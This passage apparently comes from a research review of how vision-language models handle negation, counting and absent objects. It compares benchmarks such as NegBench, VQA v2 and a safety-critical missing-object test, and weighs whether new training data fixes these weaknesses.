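*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found a hint of this pattern in models that generate text. It used GPT-4o to turn existing questions into negated ones, such as "Who did not write this book?", and gave the models two answers to choose from. Twenty open models scored on average 29.7 percentage points lower on the negated questions than on the originals. In some model families, accuracy on the negated questions fell as the models got larger, then rose again in the largest ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mid-sized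 models answer the original question well but overlook the "not", while the largest ones start to take it into account. If OpenCLIP follows the same curve, extrapolating from its flat part is too pessimistic, but nothing in the 32 models' results shows that it would.

The case against scale is also less clear in NegBench, a larger set of tests. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between four descriptions that affirm or deny particular objects, such as "A person is present in this image, but there's no fork". Most CLIP models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. On one set of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description only affirmed objects, and 3% when it only denied them. They conclude that larger models are no better. But in their appendix, the largest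 model scored about 8 points higher than the smallest on COCO photographs, about 11 points higher on PASCAL VOC photographs, and about 8 points lower on computer-generated pictures.

Translating captions from other languages into English and adding them to the training data didn't help much either. The resulting model did slightly better on negation, but still worse than guessing. It scored 20 points lower than the ordinary model on counting, but that comparison is unfair because the counting pictures came from LAION, which the ordinary model had trained on.

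Training on ordinary text seems to help with negation. LLaVA did much better than the CLIP models on NegBench, even though its image encoder is a CLIP model. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that its language model had learned about negation from general text, in which people deny things far more often than in captions. A model can apparently learn what "no" means without captions that mention absent objects. Using that knowledge to answer a question about a picture seems harder, given GPT-4o's 22.2%.

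### Newer models

The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer ones count much better. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 96–100% of pictures of dots, depending on the test conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 58–80% of them, but for only 21–25% of the crowded photographs in FSC-147. Other tests found less progress. *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026) ranks GPT-5.2 just below the much older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Pro well above both. On the image questions in *UNICBench* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-5 is within a point of GPT-4o's.

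These results weaken any claim that vision-language models can't learn to count, but they don't show that models learned to count because of scale, since developers have also added data meant for counting. *SITUATE* (2026), which presents a generated dataset for teaching models to count, notes that Qwen3-VL was heavily trained to list objects before counting them. Accuracy on crowded pictures is also a poor guide to how a model answers when the correct count is zero.

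The best evidence on how recent models handle absence comes from pictures of dangerous situations. In *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could describe the missing objects whose absence made a scene unsafe. One picture shows a man using an angle grinder with no guard, no face shield and no fire extinguisher nearby. The researchers also trained several open models on 8,770 examples and tested all the models on 1,800 others. In the table, precision is the percentage of objects a model named as missing that were judged correct, and recall is the percentage of missing objects in the reference description that the model named.

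| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.0 | 37.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7 | 45.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.4 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after training | 94.7 | 51.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.4 | 6.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after training | 95.4 | 51.1 |

On this task, training on a few thousand examples that record absences helped more than several years of general progress. The commercial models, from 2026, named fewer than half of the missing objects, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, found about as many as the best commercial model. LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, found more than any of the commercial models after this training.

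The comparison favours the trained models, though. GPT-4o drafted the reference lists and people then corrected them, so training also taught the models which absences these lists tend to include. Commercial models may have left out some items as unimportant. Qwen3-VL-8B's recall for missing relationships, such as an extinguisher not being in its box, fell from 26.1% to 22.5% after training.

### A second picture for every question

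VQA v2 was an early attempt to change the data instead of adding more of the same kind. Goyal and colleagues showed a worker a question, its answer and the 24 pictures most similar to the original picture. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. A model that uses only the question gives the same answer for both pictures, so it must get at least one wrong when their correct answers differ.

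Workers couldn't find a suitable picture for 22% of the questions, often because the object was small or the required answer was rare. For example, bananas that weren't yellow were hard to find. For another 9%, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. Even so, the spread of answers within each type of question, measured by entropy, rose by 56% on average. Goyal and colleagues published no separate figure for counting, so it is hard to tell how much the counts changed, except that "1" apparently replaced "2" as the most common answer. For a question about giraffes, most of the 24 similar pictures probably also showed giraffes, so the new answer was more likely to be "three" than "none".

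Goyal and colleagues also compared the effect of pairing with that of having more data. They trained models on the original dataset, a paired dataset of about the same size, and the full paired dataset, which was about twice as large. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on the paired test questions.

| Model | Original data | Paired data, same size | Paired data, double size |
|---|---|---|---|
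| Question only | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| d-LSTM+n-I | 47.6 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| HieCoAtt | 50.3 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 54.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Replacing the original data with the same amount of paired data raised the scores of the three image-using models by less than two points. Doubling the paired data then raised them by another two to three points. Size therefore mattered at least as much as pairing here. But the extra data were also paired, so the experiment can't show what doubling the original data would have done.

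On questions with numerical answers, training on paired data raised MCB's accuracy from 31.6% to 34.7%, almost the same as its score on the old test before pairing. A stricter measure is how often a model answers correctly for both pictures in a pair. HieCoAtt got both right for 13.5% of pairs after training on the original data and 17.7% after training on paired data. It still gave the same answer for both pictures about half the time.

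### Questions written by programs

Programs can produce any number of questions about absent objects. For GQA, released in 2019, Hudson and Manning started from Visual Genome, in which people had recorded the objects in each photograph and their attributes and relationships. A program turned these records into about 22 million questions, including some about absent objects, then dropped questions with very common answers until about 1.7 million were left. The common answers stayed the most common, but by a smaller margin, so guessing helped less. A network that received only the question still got about 41% right. GQA's questions are mainly about objects, attributes and relationships, so it supplies few of the missing zero counts.

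For LRV-Instruction, published in 2023, Liu, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4 written annotations of Visual Genome pictures and had it write about 400,000 instructions with answers. Some of the instructions are deliberately wrong. They may ask about an object that isn't in the picture, give a real object the wrong attribute or misstate a background fact, and the recorded answer corrects the mistake. The VQA v2 rules mostly excluded such false-premise questions. Liu, Lin and colleagues report that training MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl on the dataset reduced hallucinations, and that a balanced mix of correct and incorrect instructions gave the most robust model.

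Both datasets depend on the annotations being complete. If people left a small dog out of their description of a street, the program or GPT-4 may produce a question with the false answer that there is no dog. The omissions that make captions poor evidence of absence can also put wrong labels into data meant to fix that problem. TallyQA's "absurd" counting questions are less affected because COCO's object labels are nearly complete.

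For one part of the PixMo data, Molmo's developers instead had people point to every instance of a thing in a picture, so the number of points gives the count. The developers also collected requests for things that aren't in the picture, so that the model would train on cases with nothing to point to. These examples may help explain why Molmo counts well, but we can't tell from its scores how much is due to them and how much to VQA v2 and TallyQA, which it also trained on. The examples evidently didn't teach it to reject false premises in general, since Molmo-7B-D accepted most of the ones about baseball caps and other absent objects.

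### Asking people to mention what is missing

Captions could also record absences if their writers had a reason to mention them. Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. The researchers lightly adapted three sets from those for COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, and wrote the fourth to ask for counting, negation, and spatial and temporal information. They then read the captions and recorded how many contained each of these.

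| Instructions | Captions with counting | Captions with negation |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 23% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38% | 3% |
| PixMo | 43% | 12% |
| Kamath and colleagues | 39% | 52% |

The photographs were the same, so the rise from 2% to 52% can't come from a difference in what they showed, and it is much too large to be chance. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, which didn't ask for negation, had a much smaller effect on negation. Kamath and colleagues also tried the COCO instructions with a minimum of 50 words instead of 8. Half of the 50 captions included counting, but none included negation, so longer captions alone don't solve the problem.

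The experiment shows that instructions change how often people mention absences, but not whether those absences are useful. Someone who has to include a negation might write that a man isn't smiling, that a kitchen has no window or that a beach has no giraffes. Instructions also can't make up for what the photographs leave out. Most counts in the captions were "two", partly because few pictures had more than two of anything.

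### Does the new data improve a model?

Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to train a model from scratch on captions written under the new instructions, so they gave LLaVA-1.5-13B further training on about 26,000 examples: 9,000 counting questions from TallyQA and the rest from LLaVA's usual data. This brought the share of counting to 39%, the same as in the captions written under their instructions. They trained a second copy on the same number of examples, all from LLaVA's usual data, about 7% of which involved counting. Accuracy on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4% with the TallyQA questions, and to 50.7% without them.

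The control rules out an effect of extra training alone. But the gap of 3.7 points is about 19 of the test's 507 pictures, so some of it could be chance. More of it may come from the base rates. The researchers took 1,000 TallyQA questions for each count from 2 to 10, and the test also has roughly equal numbers of pictures for each of those counts. A model could therefore improve by learning that eight is as likely as two, without getting better at recognizing eight objects. To separate better counting from a better prior, the test would need different base rates from the training data.

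The experiment also did not test counts of zero. TallyQA has questions with that answer, but the researchers left them out, and the lowest count in their test is two.

Alhamoud and colleagues ran a larger experiment on negation, starting with about ten million web images and their captions. They used a language model to suggest objects that could plausibly appear in each image but weren't in its caption, and an object detector to check that those objects were absent. The language model then wrote three new captions per image that mentioned these absences. In a second set, each image had one correct caption and three incorrect ones that were hard to tell from it.

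The table gives results, in per cent, for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO. The search columns show how often the first five results included the right picture, for ordinary captions and for captions that also mention an absent object.

| Further training | Search, ordinary captions | Search, with negation | Choosing a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
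| Captions with negation | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Both new sets | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

More training on the *original* captions accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in searches with negation. But it made the model worse at choosing descriptions, while training on the captions with negation made it much better. Adding the second set raised that score further but erased the model's entire gain on ordinary searches. NegCLIP, a related model, had no such loss, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

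Tens of millions of new captions improved the handling of negation but did not come close to solving the problem. The best score was 59.4%, from a copy of CLIP trained on the second set alone, which still chose the wrong description about four times in ten.

### Better results with the same encoders

Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, got a much higher score on the same test without retraining CLIP. A small program splits a caption into what it affirms and what it denies. CLIP then measures how strongly the picture suggests the denied object. If this evidence is $e$ and the boundary between weak and strong evidence is $c$, one version of the method gives a caption that only denies the object the score

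$$2c-e.$$

If the boundary were 0.25 (an invented figure), a picture with giraffe evidence of 0.31 would score 0.19 for "no giraffe", and one with evidence of 0.18 would score 0.32. Strong evidence for a giraffe therefore counts against "no giraffe", whereas ordinary CLIP would count it in favour. In one example, ordinary CLIP's first four results for a search that excluded giraffes all contained a giraffe, and none of the new method's first four did.

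When researchers used a rule to handle the word "no" with a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions rose from 24.8% to 82.4%. The encoders had not been trained on a special negation dataset, so at least for these questions they already contained most of the information needed but lacked a way to use the word "no".

The 82.4% comes from a version that compares the evidence for all the objects named in the four descriptions, but a person asking an open question doesn't provide such a list. The method also works best for the 80 COCO categories and needs some of its own training data, including invented sentences for the program that splits captions. It can't help if the encoder produces strong evidence of sheep on an empty hillside, because "no sheep" then gets a low score and the model makes the same setting error as before.

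### Which absences should the data record?

A dataset can record only a tiny share of the objects missing from a photograph, and choosing them at random would waste most of the effort. Recent models already correctly identify nearly all randomly chosen absent objects in the POPE benchmark as absent, and training on a car park labelled "no giraffes" does little to stop a model from reporting giraffes on an empty savannah. Alhamoud and colleagues therefore chose absent objects that usually accompany those in the picture, such as a fork missing from a picture of people making pies.

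Jiang and colleagues chose which absences to mention according to the purpose of the caption. They point out that mentioning the lack of a basketball may be correct but trivial, whereas a missing guard on a grinder matters to anyone checking for danger. This gives the writer a reason to mention one absence and not another, but it also limits the result to one use, because a model trained to notice missing helmets has had no particular training in noticing that an image contains no sheep.

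The wording of training captions can also cause problems. ConCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on negated captions that all followed one template. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it separated affirmative captions from negated ones but gave nearly the same internal representation to every negated caption, so it barely distinguished "no dog" from "no giraffe". More varied captions should reduce this problem, but language models write most of them and can produce questions that users would seldom ask, such as who did not write a book.

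### Could negative examples make models say "no" too often?

Adding absences changes the base rates, and the new ones can be wrong as well. Suppose developers add negative examples until a chair is absent in half of the training questions about chairs at tables, while nine in ten of the tables in users' pictures have one. A user then submits a dark photograph in which no chair is clearly visible, and such photographs are three times as common when there is no chair. The model's odds of a chair are 1:3, or 25%, so it answers "no". The correct odds for this user are 9:3, or 75%. (All these numbers are invented.)

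Little direct evidence shows how often this happens. In POPE's random setting, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" less often than it should have according to the labels, but much of the difference comes from wrong labels. The balanced mix worked best for LRV-Instruction, but only on its developers' tests, which may not match the questions users ask.

Standard caption scores wouldn't reveal that a model describes missing objects as present. Jiang and colleagues removed words such as "no" and "without" from correct descriptions of missing safety equipment, so that each description wrongly indicated that the equipment was present. These false descriptions scored 90.0 on METEOR, which compares the words of a caption with those of a reference, while the best model scored 51.2. A developer who chose training data by METEOR would have no reason to prefer captions that report absences correctly.

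The trained models could have the opposite fault. Every training caption listed something missing, so a model could learn to report that there is no fire extinguisher whenever it sees a building site. That would usually be correct on the test, which comes from the same collection. To test whether the models check for the extinguisher, we would need photographs of well-equipped sites, where the right answer is that nothing is missing.
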